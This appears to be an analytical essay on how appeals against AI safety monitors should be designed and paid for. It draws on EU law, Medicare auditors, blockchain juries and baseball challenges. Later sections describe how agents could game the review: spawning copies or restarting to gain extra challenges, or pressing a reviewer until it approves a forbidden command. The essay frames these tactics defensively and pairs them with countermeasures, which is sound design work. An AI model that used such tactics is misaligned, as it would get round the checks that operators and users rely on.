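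There should also be a consequence for missing the deadline. Requiring the operator to restore the account would give it a reason to hire enough reviewers, but the operator might also rush them. Automatic restoration would be dangerous when the suspected violation involves weapons, so in those cases a late appeal should go to a more senior reviewer instead.

Written reasons take time, but they make careless decisions easier to spot. They also help the user judge whether a further appeal is worthwhile and help the operator see what its monitor got wrong. But they don't guarantee a good decision. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment recommendations did more damage when they came with a simple explanation. A reviewer who copies the monitor's explanation into a rejection letter may only make a mistake look convincing, so the reasons should respond to what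 the appellant said.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Losing an account needed for work might well be significant enough, but a blocked command almost certainly isn't. The right belongs to individuals, so a company whose account is closed can't use it.

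The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft from the member states appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February and negotiations can start only after that. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

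Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act already prohibits online platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. A platform therefore can't let a model reject weak appeals on its own, so a cheap first check saves less. Outsiders can't easily tell whether platforms comply. Arimont asked the Commission how it enforces the rule, and pointed out that the success rate of internal complaints in HateAid's tests fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. At Claude.ai, the rule applies only to the features that fall under the Act.

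The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay adequate compensation if it can't. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

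Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly harms them, but no right to have the decision reviewed. The high-risk category includes some systems that employers use to monitor workers, but probably not a chatbot company's ordinary checks on its customers. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, in most of the relevant cases to December 2027, so the right may be of little practical use before then.

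## Does charging the operator for reversed verdicts improve the monitor?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises users compensation when an appeal succeeds, so the company loses little from a wrongful flag beyond the cost of the review and perhaps a customer. Europe's platforms pay for appeals whether or not their decisions were right, which gives them little reason to make fewer mistakes. Charging the operator only for reversed verdicts looks like a better incentive, but its effect depends on how many wrongly flagged users appeal, and the operator can influence that number.

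### How the charge moves the threshold

The threshold rule for blocked commands applies to other verdicts too. If *L* is the harm of a missed violation and *H* the harm of a wrongful flag, the threshold that minimizes total expected harm is *H*/(*L* + *H*). With *L* at €500 and *H* at €50, that is about 9.1%.

Suppose the operator bears all of *L*, perhaps because violators damage its own systems, but loses nothing from a wrongful flag except a payment *P* when a reviewer reverses it. If a share *a* of wrongly flagged users appeal and a share *r* of those win, a wrongful flag costs the operator *arP* on average. Its own best threshold is therefore *arP*/(*L* + *arP*).

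Suppose *P* is €50, which fully compensates the user. If 3.5% of wronged users appeal and 80% of those win, the average charge per wrongful flag is only €1.40, and the operator's threshold is 0.28%. The operator would flag a session even if the odds were 300 to 1 that the user had done nothing wrong. To bring the threshold up to 9.1%, *arP* has to equal €50, so *P* has to be about €1,786.

The 3.5% comes from Anthropic's appeals per ban in early 2026 and is only illustrative, because nobody has published the appeal rate among wrongly banned users. If that rate were 28%, *P* would need to be only €223. The operator may also lose some wronged users as customers. If those losses cost the operator €20 per wrongful flag, the charge has to cover only the remaining €30, and *P* falls from €1,786 to €1,071.

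### Multiplying the payment

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply the same reasoning to punitive damages, which are damages above the harm done. They argue that courts should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, because the extra payment makes up for the cases in which the injurer pays nothing. Here the operator pays for 2.8% of its wrongful flags, so each payment has to be about 36 times the harm.

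This calculation treats the appeal rate as fixed, but a larger payment attracts more appeals. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, describe an injury for which one victim in ten sues. If courts multiply damages by ten and every victim then sues, the injurer pays ten times the harm. They estimate that the right multiplier for American injury cases as a whole is about two.

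If wronged users received €1,786 for a successful appeal, nearly all of them would appeal. If all of them did, the operator would pay an average of €1,429 per wrongful flag and would raise its threshold to 74%, letting through many sessions that were probably violations. At that appeal rate, a payment of €62.50 would have been enough. Violators would appeal too, since even a 5% chance of €1,786 is worth €89.

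The operator could instead pay more than the user receives. Katz describes work by Polinsky and Che showing that good incentives generally require separating the two amounts, because what the defendant pays affects how the defendant behaves, and what the plaintiff receives affects how many people sue. For example, the operator might pay €1,786 for each reversal, with €50 going to the user and the rest to a fund for reviews. The €50 would add only €2.50 to a violator's expected gain from an appeal.

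Large payments may also fall on the wrong people. Polinsky and Shavell note that punitive damages against a company often fall on its shareholders and customers rather than on the employees at fault. An AI company might recover the money by raising subscription prices, so users in general would pay for the monitor's mistakes.

The appeals can also cost more than the better behaviour is worth. In an example from Hylton and Miceli, an accident does $100 of harm and has a 75% chance of happening, which a $20 precaution would reduce to 25%. The precaution is worthwhile, but the injurer takes it only if victims can sue. If a lawsuit costs each side $61, the total expected cost is $75.50 when victims can sue and $75 when they can't. Charging the operator for wrongly blocked commands could easily cost more than it saves too, since each wrong block does so little harm.

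### When missed violations harm other people

The example so far assumes that the operator bears all the harm from missed violations. If it bears only a tenth, or €50, the €1,786 payment raises its threshold for flagging to 50/(50 + 50), or 50%. It would then let through a session with a 40% chance of being a violation, even though flagging that session would cost the user an expected €30 and letting it through would cost everyone together an expected €200.

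An operator that loses business when it flags wrongly may flag too little even without a charge. If each wrongful flag costs it €20, its threshold is already 20/70, or 29%. Any charge for reversals moves it further above the best threshold of 9.1%.

This case probably fits some violations better than others. A customer who copies a model harms the company, while one who uses it to help build a weapon mostly harms strangers. But Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, which a company that ignored harm to strangers would be unlikely to do. Fear of regulation or a scandal may make an operator act as if it bore much more of the loss than it legally does.

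The threshold is correct whenever the operator bears the same share of the harm from misses as of the harm from wrongful flags. If it bears a tenth of the harm from misses, a payment of €179 would make it bear a tenth of the harm from wrongful flags and bring the threshold back to 9.1%. However, someone would have to estimate that share for each type of violation, and the operator would still have too little reason to make its monitor more accurate.

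Charging the operator for misses as well would solve both problems in principle, but this is hard to do because the people harmed rarely learn that a monitor let something through. If one miss in a hundred came to light, the operator would have to pay €45,000 for each discovered miss to make up for the €450 per miss that it doesn't bear. It would also have a strong reason not to look for misses in its own logs, and after a catastrophe it might be unable to pay.

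### Correcting the monitor's probabilities

Charging the operator for reversed verdicts can move the monitor's threshold for flagging without making it any better at telling violations from permitted conduct. Suppose the monitor gives a score of 95% to both mass sign-ups from one device and ordinary security tests. The sign-ups are violations 95% of the time, but the tests only 5% of the time. The monitor should flag the sign-ups and not the tests, but no threshold can separate them because they have the same score.

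With the same harms as before, flagging one session of each type has an expected cost of €50, and letting both through costs €500. Correcting the scores so that the monitor flags only the sign-up reduces the expected cost to €27.50. An operator that bears all the harm from misses and pays an average of €50 per wrongful flag therefore saves €22.50 per pair by improving the calibration. An operator that pays only €1.40 per wrongful flag has no reason to improve it. Even if it learned the true probabilities, it would keep flagging the security tests, because their probability of 5% is far above its threshold of 0.28%.

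The size of the charge also determines which improvements are worth buying for the operator. Suppose a better model costs €20,000 and would prevent 1,000 wrongful flags a year, saving users €50,000. At €1.40 per wrongful flag, the operator would save only €1,400, so it would turn the model down. If the operator bore a tenth of the harm from misses, the €179 payment would lead it to set the right threshold, but the better model would save it only €5,000, so it would still turn the model down.

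### What the monitor can learn from reversals

The operator may want to retrain the monitor on the mistakes that reversals reveal, but these examples come only from verdicts that users appealed. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 sessions of one type, of which 600 are violations and 400 are innocent. If 10% of the innocent users and 1% of the violators appeal, and the reviewer is always right, the operator gets 40 reversals and 6 rulings in its favour.

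Such sessions are actually violations 60% of the time. A monitor trained only on those 46 rulings would estimate 13%. If the operator also counted every unappealed flag as correct, the estimate would rise to 96%.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known answer. For example, a bank never finds out whether the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid.

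Appeals by flagged users also contain no sessions that the monitor let through. Retraining on reversals alone can therefore teach the monitor to stop flagging something, but not to start. The monitor will improve most for the people who appeal most, such as businesses with staff to handle the paperwork. Reversals still help the operator find faults, but it needs a random sample of other cases to measure how common those faults are.

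### Cheaper ways to cut the bill

With *P* at €1,786 and a 3.5% appeal rate, preventing a wrongful flag saves the operator €50 on average, while discouraging a wronged user who was about to appeal saves it €1,429. Multiplying the payment to make up for missing appeals therefore rewards the operator much more for each appeal it discourages. If the operator halved the appeal rate by making the form harder to find, its bill would halve and its threshold would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%.

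A regulator could remove this reward by raising the payment whenever wronged users appealed less often. But it would need to know the appeal rate for those users specifically, because the overall rate could also fall if the monitor started catching more fraudsters, who rarely appeal.

Operators may have reasons to withhold help even if they aren't charged for reversed verdicts. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a bank that can tell rejected loan applicants how to qualify. Some applicants share this advice online, and others use it to falsify their applications, so the bank often does best by advising few applicants or none. Subsidies that make the advice cheaper to follow lead the bank to give more of it. The model concerns recourse, not appeals, but an operator that explains its verdicts faces a similar risk, and a charge for reversals gives it another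 reason to say little.

The operator could also switch to sanctions that users can't appeal. If it were charged only for reversed account bans, it might slow down a suspected account or give it a weaker model instead of banning it. This could be an improvement, since milder sanctions do less harm to innocent users. But if the operator doesn't tell the user, as with Anthropic's originally invisible safeguards on Fable 5, the mistake may last much longer than a ban that the user could have contested.

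### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, has long made some of its auditors give up money when they lose an appeal. These auditors, private firms called recovery audit contractors, look for mistakes in claims that Medicare has already paid. If they find an overpayment, the hospital, doctor or supplier has to return the money unless it wins an appeal. According to *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016*, a report by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the auditors' basic fees were 10.4% to 14.4% of the sums they corrected, and somewhat more for medical equipment.

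Medicare had traditionally given its contractors fixed annual budgets. Congressional Research Service (2009) reported criticism that the new fees encouraged auditors to deny claims aggressively. In the original pilot, an auditor had to return its fee only if it lost at the first level of appeal, according to AAPC's *Recovery Audit Contractors*. Medicare later required auditors to return the fee if they lost at any level.

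Returning the fee cancels the auditor's gain but imposes no further penalty. Suppose an auditor earns a 12% fee, or $600, for denying a $5,000 claim. Even if the denial has a 60% chance of being reversed, the auditor still expects to earn $240 before expenses. To make that denial unprofitable, Medicare would have to charge the auditor more than $400 for a reversal, on top of taking back the fee. As another safeguard, Medicare requires auditors to get its approval before they begin widespread reviews of a new type.

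The published reversal rates are often high, but they measure different things.

| Fiscal year | Payments corrected | Share reversed | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $939 million | Nearly 44% | Appealed claims |
| 2013 | $3.75 billion | 18.1% | Appealed claims, some counted more than once |
| 2016 | $474 million | 41.9% | Decisions at all levels of appeal |
| 2019 | Not given | 56% | First-level appeals won at least in part |

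The 2011 figures are from JD Supra's *Annual Report Shows Meteoric Rise in RAC*, and the 2013 figures are from Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*. JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2013 RAC Report to Congress* warns that the 18.1% may be misleading, because a claim appealed at several levels could be counted several times. The 151,645 reversals are about 30% of the 500,629 claims that providers initially appealed that year.

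By contrast, an independent contractor that checked random samples of the auditors' findings scored every auditor at 91% or higher for accuracy for 2016. Part of the gap between these scores and the appeal results comes from which denials providers appeal. If 9% of denials were wrong, and providers appealed all of those plus enough others to reach the 2013 appeal rate of 30.7%, reviewers would reverse about 29% of the appeals.

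CMS explains that providers also often win by sending in documents the auditor never had, or by correcting a billing code. The auditor may then have been right about the claim as first submitted. Judges at the third level of appeal also have more freedom than auditors to depart from Medicare's local rules. A charge for every reversal would make auditors pay even when they had made no mistake.

The fees may not be the main reason for the reversals either. *Medicare Appeals Process*, a report by Congress's audit office, compared appeals against recovery auditors with other Medicare appeals from 2010 to 2014. Providers' success rates were often lower against the auditors than in other appeals at the first level, but generally higher at the third. LeadingAge reports that a separate programme of home-health reviews by one of Medicare's regular contractors had an accuracy rate of 97.7% in 2024,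 yet reviewers overturned 51.6% of claims at the first appeal.

### Who paid for Medicare's backlog?

Third-level appeals rose 936%, from 41,733 in 2010 to 432,534 in 2014. Hospital and other inpatient claims that recovery auditors had denied accounted for 140 of these appeals in 2010 and 216,271, half the total, in 2014. Over the same period, the budget of the office that hears them grew by only 16%. In 2014, judges missed the legal deadline, generally 90 days, in 96% of their decisions. By 2015, the average appeal took 689 days.

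The auditors did not pay for those hearings. Medicare could use some of the money they recovered for the first two levels of appeal, but GAO notes that the offices handling the third and fourth levels received none of it. If Medicare had already collected the disputed money, it also owed interest to providers who won at the third level or above. It estimated that late decisions had cost it an extra $17.8 million in interest between 2010 and 2015.

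The hospitals bore much of the cost of waiting. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s Efforts To Curb Backlog Of Appeals Not Sufficient, GAO Reports* cites the American Hospital Association's complaint that the delays had tied up billions of dollars. The association blamed the backlog on the auditors' fees and doubted that anything short of fundamental reform would have a lasting effect. It had an interest in weaker audits because it represents the hospitals whose claims the auditors denied. Some equipment suppliers and state agencies also added to the backlog by filing very large numbers of appeals.

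### Medicare's reforms

Medicare announced reforms in late 2014. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* says auditors would no longer receive a fee until the provider had exhausted the second level of appeal. They would also have to keep their first-level overturn rate below 10% and their accuracy at 95% or more. An auditor that fell short could face limits on how many medical records it could request.

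Limiting an auditor's record requests penalises it more than making it return a fee, because the limit reduces what it can earn from future reviews. Delaying the fee is a milder change, because auditors could still receive it before a case reached the third level of appeal, though they had to return it if they lost. Providers were most likely to win at that level, where judges fully reversed 54% of the cases they decided on the merits in 2014.

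CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) lists the overturn limit among the changes completed by October 2016. But RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that the auditors denied about 35,000 claims in 2019, and that providers appealed almost 20,000 of those denials and won 56% of the appeals at least in part. Providers therefore overturned roughly a third of all denials, fully or partly. These results don't necessarily breach the 10% limit, which excludes denials for missing documents and claims that providers corrected on appeal.

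Later spending figures also show no clear improvement. According to CMS's *Appendices*, the auditors collected $464.7 million in overpayments in 2022, and first-level reviewers overturned $115.7 million. That is about 25%, but some of those reversals may concern money collected in earlier years, so the true reversal rate could be higher or lower.

The number of audits fell sharply at first. The auditors corrected $3.75 billion in 2013, but by 2018 they identified about $89 million in overpayments, according to The O&P EDGE. The reforms don't explain the whole drop, because Medicare and Congress separately stopped most reviews of short hospital stays between October 2013 and the end of 2015. Fewer audits also meant fewer chances to catch real overpayments. In 2016, the auditors collected less than 1% of the estimated $41 billion in improper payments.

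### Paying only for unreasonable verdicts

Under the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980, the American government pays the legal fees of many people and smaller organisations that beat it in court, unless it shows that its position was "substantially justified". The Supreme Court has interpreted this to mean that a reasonable person could have thought the position correct. The agency that lost generally pays from its own budget. Katz describes a similar rule for tax disputes.

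The Act covers legal fees, and most people who appeal against an AI monitor have none. But an operator could use the same test to decide when to compensate a user. It would compensate someone it banned on weak evidence, but not someone who later disproved a reasonable verdict with a new document.

This rule could also reduce the problem of harm to strangers. If the operator pays for a reversed flag only when the evidence put the probability of a violation below 9.1%, a large payment doesn't push its threshold up to 50%, because flags above 9.1% carry no charge. If the operator bears a tenth of the harm from misses and loses no business from wrongful flags, any payment of at least €179 keeps its threshold at 9.1%. Setting the payment too high would do much less damage than under a rule that charges for every reversal.

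However, the rule works only if the reviewer can tell what the evidence justified. Medicare's 10% limit has a similar weakness, because an auditor can protect its record by attributing a denial to missing documents. An operator could likewise attribute each reversal to new information from the user. If the reviewer relied on the monitor's own score, the operator would also have a reason to build a monitor that overstates its confidence.

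## Can deposits, stakes or limited challenges replace fees?

A wrongly flagged user pays the same fee as a violator, and a loser-pays rule can leave an innocent person with a large bill. An operator could instead make appellants risk something they lose only if the appeal fails: a deposit, a stake in an online arbitration scheme, or the right to challenge again. An AI agent has no money for a deposit or a stake, but it can lose the right to challenge again.

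### Refundable deposits

With the 10,000 closed accounts, a deposit worked because violators nearly always forfeited it and wronged users usually got it back. Loser-pays has the same advantage, but the loser's bill rises with the cost of the review. If an outside body charged €500 per appeal, an innocent user who lost would lose €505 under loser-pays. With a €10 deposit, which would still deter the violators, the same user would lose €15. The operator would have to pay most of the body's charges, but for far fewer appeals than if review were free.

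A deposit is also easier to collect than a bill, because the operator already has the money when it rejects the appeal.

If everyone pays the same deposit, an amount high enough to deter some violators will also deter some wronged users. A violator who values an account at €2,000 and has a 5% chance of winning expects to gain €100 from an appeal, so only a deposit above €100 deters them. A wronged user with €20 at stake and an 80% chance of winning gives up once the deposit passes €55. A deposit also shuts out people who can't raise the money. Someone with €40 in the bank can't pay €50, even if they are certain to get it back.

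An operator could set the deposit at one month's subscription, which might be €20 or €200 depending on the plan. If the violator were on the €200 plan, both people above would behave as intended, but a fraudster could switch to the cheaper plan. Waivers for people on low incomes are harder to justify than they were for British tribunal fees, because checking someone's income could cost more than a €20 deposit brings in.

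### Accord: paying for a bigger jury

Some online arbitration schemes make both the appellant and the jurors put money at risk. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes one for Solana, a blockchain on which programs can hold money and pay it out automatically. Such a program can't judge whether a freelancer did good work, so it sends the question to jurors who have put up collateral.

In Schuh's example, a client has set aside 2,000 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) to pay a developer, and claims the developer didn't deliver. The program that holds the money files the dispute and pays a fee of 20 USDC, with 5 for each of three jurors and 5 for a bounty pool. A random draw picks the jurors. People with more collateral are more likely to be picked, but each juror has one vote. The jurors read the evidence, submit sealed votes and then reveal them.

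Suppose two jurors favour a refund and one favours the developer. If nobody appeals within 72 hours, the ruling becomes final and the client gets the 2,000 USDC back. The two jurors in the majority earn 7 USDC each and share the 200 units of collateral that the third loses. The filer gets back the unused 5 USDC. The process takes about four days and costs the filer 15 USDC.

Anyone can appeal. Each appeal goes to a new panel with twice as many jurors as the previous one, plus one more, up to a maximum of 31. The appellant pays the new panel's fees, posts an equal bond and adds 5 USDC to the bounty pool.

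| Appeal | Jurors | Panel fees | Bond | Bounty pool | Total due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 75 USDC |
| Second | 15 | 75 | 75 | 5 | 155 USDC |
| Third | 31 | 155 | 155 | 5 | 315 USDC |

Jurors in every round gain or lose depending on the final ruling. If an appeal overturns a 2–1 decision by the first panel, the dissenter takes that round's whole pot and the other two jurors lose collateral. Jurors therefore have a reason to vote for whatever they expect the final, largest panel to decide.

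An appellant gets a share of the bounty pool if the appeal changes the result and that panel's verdict becomes the final ruling. After one appeal the pool holds 10 USDC, so a successful appellant recovers 45 of the 75 USDC and is 30 out of pocket. An unsuccessful one also gets the bond back and loses 40: the panel's fees and, presumably, the contribution to the pool. (Schuh says that bonds are refundable when the dispute ends, but the formula for jurors' pay also allows for forfeited bonds, which would make losing more expensive.)

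Winning or losing therefore changes the appellant's bill by only 10 USDC, so the charge is closer to an ordinary fee than to a refundable deposit. A first appeal with 2,000 USDC at stake is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about 2%, but with 20 USDC at stake, even someone certain to win would end up 10 USDC worse off. The bounty also doesn't keep up with the price of appealing. By the third appeal, the pool holds 20 USDC and the appellant must pay 315 USDC. An operator using Accord could refund successful appellants itself, because Schuh leaves it to each application to decide what the parties owe each other.

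The larger panels are meant to be more accurate. If each juror is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 57% of the time and a majority of 31 is right 71% of the time. If each juror is right 90% of the time, three jurors already reach 97%, so appeals add little. Adding jurors helps much less when they share the same misconception. A panel of 31 copies of one AI model might be hardly more accurate than a single copy.

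Larger panels also make bribery more expensive, but only if the wronged party keeps appealing. By Schuh's formula, assuming the collateral is also in USDC, an attacker who has to win all four rounds must bribe 30 jurors at a cost of at least 6,150 USDC. If the wronged party gives up after the first ruling, the attacker needs to bribe only two jurors, and the minimum cost falls to 410 USDC, far less than the 2,000 in dispute. Schuh admits that "nothing forces a losing party to appeal" and that the attacker could even pay the victim to let the deadline pass.

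### Kleros and Aragon Court

Accord borrows most of its economic design from Kleros, which has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2019. Kleros also doubles the panel and adds one member at each appeal. By March 2023 it had resolved more than 1,500 disputes, on matters such as insurance and token listings, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). Kleros's rival, Aragon Court, had resolved fewer than 50.

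Those counts don't show how many rulings people appealed or how many appeals succeeded. According to a description of the Kleros design published by Nethermind, most parties won't appeal, or will appeal only a moderate number of times, because the fees rise so quickly. A low appeal rate would therefore be poor evidence that the jurors were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had yet studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converged on the truth was still conjecture.

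Aragon Court, by contrast, required the appellant to deposit three times the new panel's fees and the other side to deposit twice those fees to confirm the appeal, according to Aragon's *Appeals*. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to deposit its own money to defend a ban.

### Baseball's challenge system

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Strikes count against the batter and balls count in the batter's favour. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately, and a camera system gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning receives one.

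In sports challenges, a person makes the first decision and a machine reviews it, which is the reverse of AI monitoring. The review is also quick and almost free, so the limit on challenges is mainly for keeping the game moving rather than saving money.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers, who rarely challenged, 40%. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto had the highest success rate, 81%. The Cincinnati Reds gained the most runs from challenges, a net 16.8, and Cleveland lost the most, a net 13.4. These totals presumably count opponents' successful challenges against a team, so they don't purely measure skill. In the first 25 playoff games, players challenged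 more often and won 59% of the time, according to Blum's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (2026).

Many wrong calls still stood. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that among calls that were wrong by one to three inches and that a team could still have challenged, batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players may have missed some of these errors, since they have about a second to decide and can't see the tracking data, or they may have been saving their challenges.

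### The hidden price of a challenge

A challenge is free to make, but a team that loses one may have none left when a later, important call goes wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss in runs. Let *q* be the chance that the challenge succeeds, *G* the runs the team gains on average from a corrected call, and *L* the runs it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A challenge is worthwhile if *qG* exceeds (1 − *q*)*L*. The same condition determines whether an appeal is worth filing when it requires a refundable deposit of *L* and has no preparation cost.

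In one game, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals didn't challenge a called third strike that was outside the zone and ended the inning with two runners on base. A correction would have been worth 0.782 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost one of two challenges, worth about 0.09 runs, so challenging made sense if the chance of success was above 10.3%. In another game, Cincinnati's Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first pitch with the bases empty. The correction was worth only 0.032 runs, so Lowe needed to be about 73% sure for the challenge to make sense.

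Losing a challenge matters more when fewer remain. For a correction worth 0.1 runs early in the game, a home batter should challenge above a 47% chance of success if the team has two challenges left and above 61% if it has one. Lee and colleagues found that players mostly challenged at similar rates in either situation, which suggests that they took little account of this difference. Tennis players seem to have done better. Lee and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Abramitzky and others, in which players' challenges were close to the best strategy.

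Pipping-Gamón and colleagues then applied their rule to 983 games from the second half of the season.

| | Actual decisions | Calculated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs recovered per game | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The policy loses more challenges but recovers 18.5% more value. The calculation leaves every later pitch unchanged, so it measures the value of the corrected calls, not changes in the final score. The result is still a reason not to judge appellants by how often they win, because someone who appeals only when certain will miss many errors worth challenging.

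An unused challenge is worthless once the game ends, so teams have little reason to save one late in the game. In figures up to June, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Someone contesting a closed account similarly has no later verdict to save a challenge for. A violator would lose nothing by appealing, so a deposit suits account bans better than a limit on challenges. An agent that may face several blocks in one task, however, has a reason to save its challenges.

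### An allowance for agents

Suppose an operator gives an agent two challenges per task. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent can send the case to a slower and more expensive reviewer and point to evidence the monitor may have overlooked. If the reviewer reverses the block, the agent gets the challenge back. After two failed challenges, it has to accept every block or ask the user. This allowance would count only failed challenges, unlike the limits on repeated denials in Codex and Claude Code, which count all blocks, including wrongful ones.

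Suppose the agent is tidying up a software project. The monitor blocks it from deleting a temporary folder, and the agent challenges the block, citing the message in which the user asked for the deletion. The reviewer agrees with the agent, so it still has two challenges. The monitor then blocks a force push. The agent argues that the user's request to "clean up" covered the push, but the reviewer disagrees, so the agent has one challenge left.

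The agent should now be more selective. Suppose a failed challenge would use up its last one, which would cost the user $2 on average in later interruptions. If the agent can get around a block with a 50-cent retry, a challenge is worthwhile only above an 80% chance of success. If the block would take up ten minutes of a developer's time, worth $10, a 17% chance is enough.

That calculation leaves out the harm from mistaken reversals. If the reviewer approves 5% of the dangerous commands it sees, and each approved command does $500 of damage, a challenge to a correct block causes $25 of damage on average. The operator should therefore exclude the most dangerous actions from the allowance, however confident the agent is.

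An agent may judge poorly when to challenge, and might waste both challenges on the first two blocks. The limit still protects the operator, which pays for at most two unsuccessful reviews per task. A user's wealth doesn't affect how many challenges the agent gets unless the operator sells extra ones, which would amount to charging a fee again.

### How many challenges an agent needs

An agent that contested only wrongful blocks would never need more than one challenge if the reviewer were perfect. A larger allowance makes up for the reviewer's mistakes. The table assumes that the reviewer reverses 80% of wrongful blocks, that its errors are independent, and that the agent challenges every wrongful block and no others.

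| Harmless actions | False positive rate | Wrongful blocks, on average | Failed challenges, on average | Chance of using up two challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 20 | 4 | 91% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 42.5 | 8.5 | Over 99% |

Two challenges are about right for the first task. The second task is ten times as long, and the agent would need eight challenges to cut its chance of running out to 5%. An operator could start with two and add one for roughly every 750 further actions. In the third task, the monitor has the error rate of Claude Code's fast first stage on its own. A monitor that inaccurate needs fixing, because it makes too many errors for any modest allowance to cover.

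Since real errors cluster, an agent may still lose both challenges within minutes, and should then ask the user.

### Who should hold the allowance?

If each agent has its own allowance of challenges, a user can get more challenges by starting more agents. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves a forbidden command 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. One agent with two challenges has about a 10% chance of getting the command approved. Ten copies with two challenges each have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. An agent that splits its work among ten helpers creates the same problem, even if nobody intends it.

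Restarting an agent has a similar effect if it resets the number of remaining challenges to two. The operator should therefore keep the count on its own servers, under the user's account. Once a challenge is rejected, no copy of the agent working on the same task should be able to raise it again without new evidence.

Accord has a related weakness because one person can join a jury pool under several keys. Schuh partly addresses this by letting a pool require a credential from an outside issuer for each key, which makes extra seats harder to get but still possible. An operator could similarly tie allowances to paid accounts or verified businesses.

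When a user's agents share an allowance of challenges, one careless agent can use up those the others need. Baseball teams have the same problem, because batters and catchers share two challenges and batters waste more of them. If 200 developers at a firm shared an allowance, each would have little reason to save a challenge for a stranger. It is probably best to give each user a separate allowance and limit the failed challenges per task, so that one agent can't use it all up. The firm should see the results, since it can correct the settings that cause repeated wrongful blocks.

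An agent that restarts after a crash may not remember which challenges it has already lost. The operator should give it a record of them, or it may use its last challenge on an argument that the reviewer has already rejected.

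## How can users, agents and operators exploit the rules?

A rule that gives each agent two challenges is meant to help honest appellants, but an agent can exploit it by starting ten copies of itself to get twenty. Users, operators and outside reviewers can also exploit the rules, and the rule on who pays for appeals largely determines which tactics are worthwhile.

| Who | Tactic | What invites it | Countermeasure |
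|---|---|---|---|
| User | Files a weak appeal written by AI | Free or cheap review | Deposits, waiting times, limits per person |
| Agent | Repeats a request, or argues for it until the reviewer gives in | Failed requests that cost nothing | A limit on failures, and a reviewer that doesn't read the agent's arguments |
| Operator | Makes the appeal form hard to find | A charge for each appeal or reversal | A direct link in every notice |
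| Operator | Sends template refusals | Deadlines without checks on quality | Test appeals with known answers |
| Operator | Relabels a sanction so that nobody can appeal | A right that covers only some verdicts | A right that depends on the harm to the user |
| Operator | Gives in early to avoid a ruling | Precedents that only a ruling can set | Rulings even after the operator gives in |
| Outside reviewer | Favours users to attract more cases | A fee per case and a free choice of reviewer | Random assignment of cases |

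### When an appeal costs nothing to write

In the case of 10,000 closed accounts, preparing an appeal cost €5. This deterred the 4,500 violators who valued their account at €20, because a 5% chance of getting it back was worth only €1 to them. If a chatbot writes the appeals for free, all 4,500 will file.

| Rule | Appeals if writing costs €5 | Appeals if writing is free | Review bill if writing is free | Correct flags reversed if writing is free |
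|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free review | 5,500 | 10,000 | €200,000 | 450 |
| €10 deposit | 1,000 | 5,500 | €110,000 | 225 |
| €20 deposit | 1,000 | 1,000 | €20,000 | 0 |

The reviewer corrects the same 800 wrongful flags in every case, because all the wronged users were already appealing. The €10 deposit no longer deters violators with €200 at stake, because they no longer have to spend €5 on writing an appeal. They expect to gain €10 from appealing and to forfeit €9.50.

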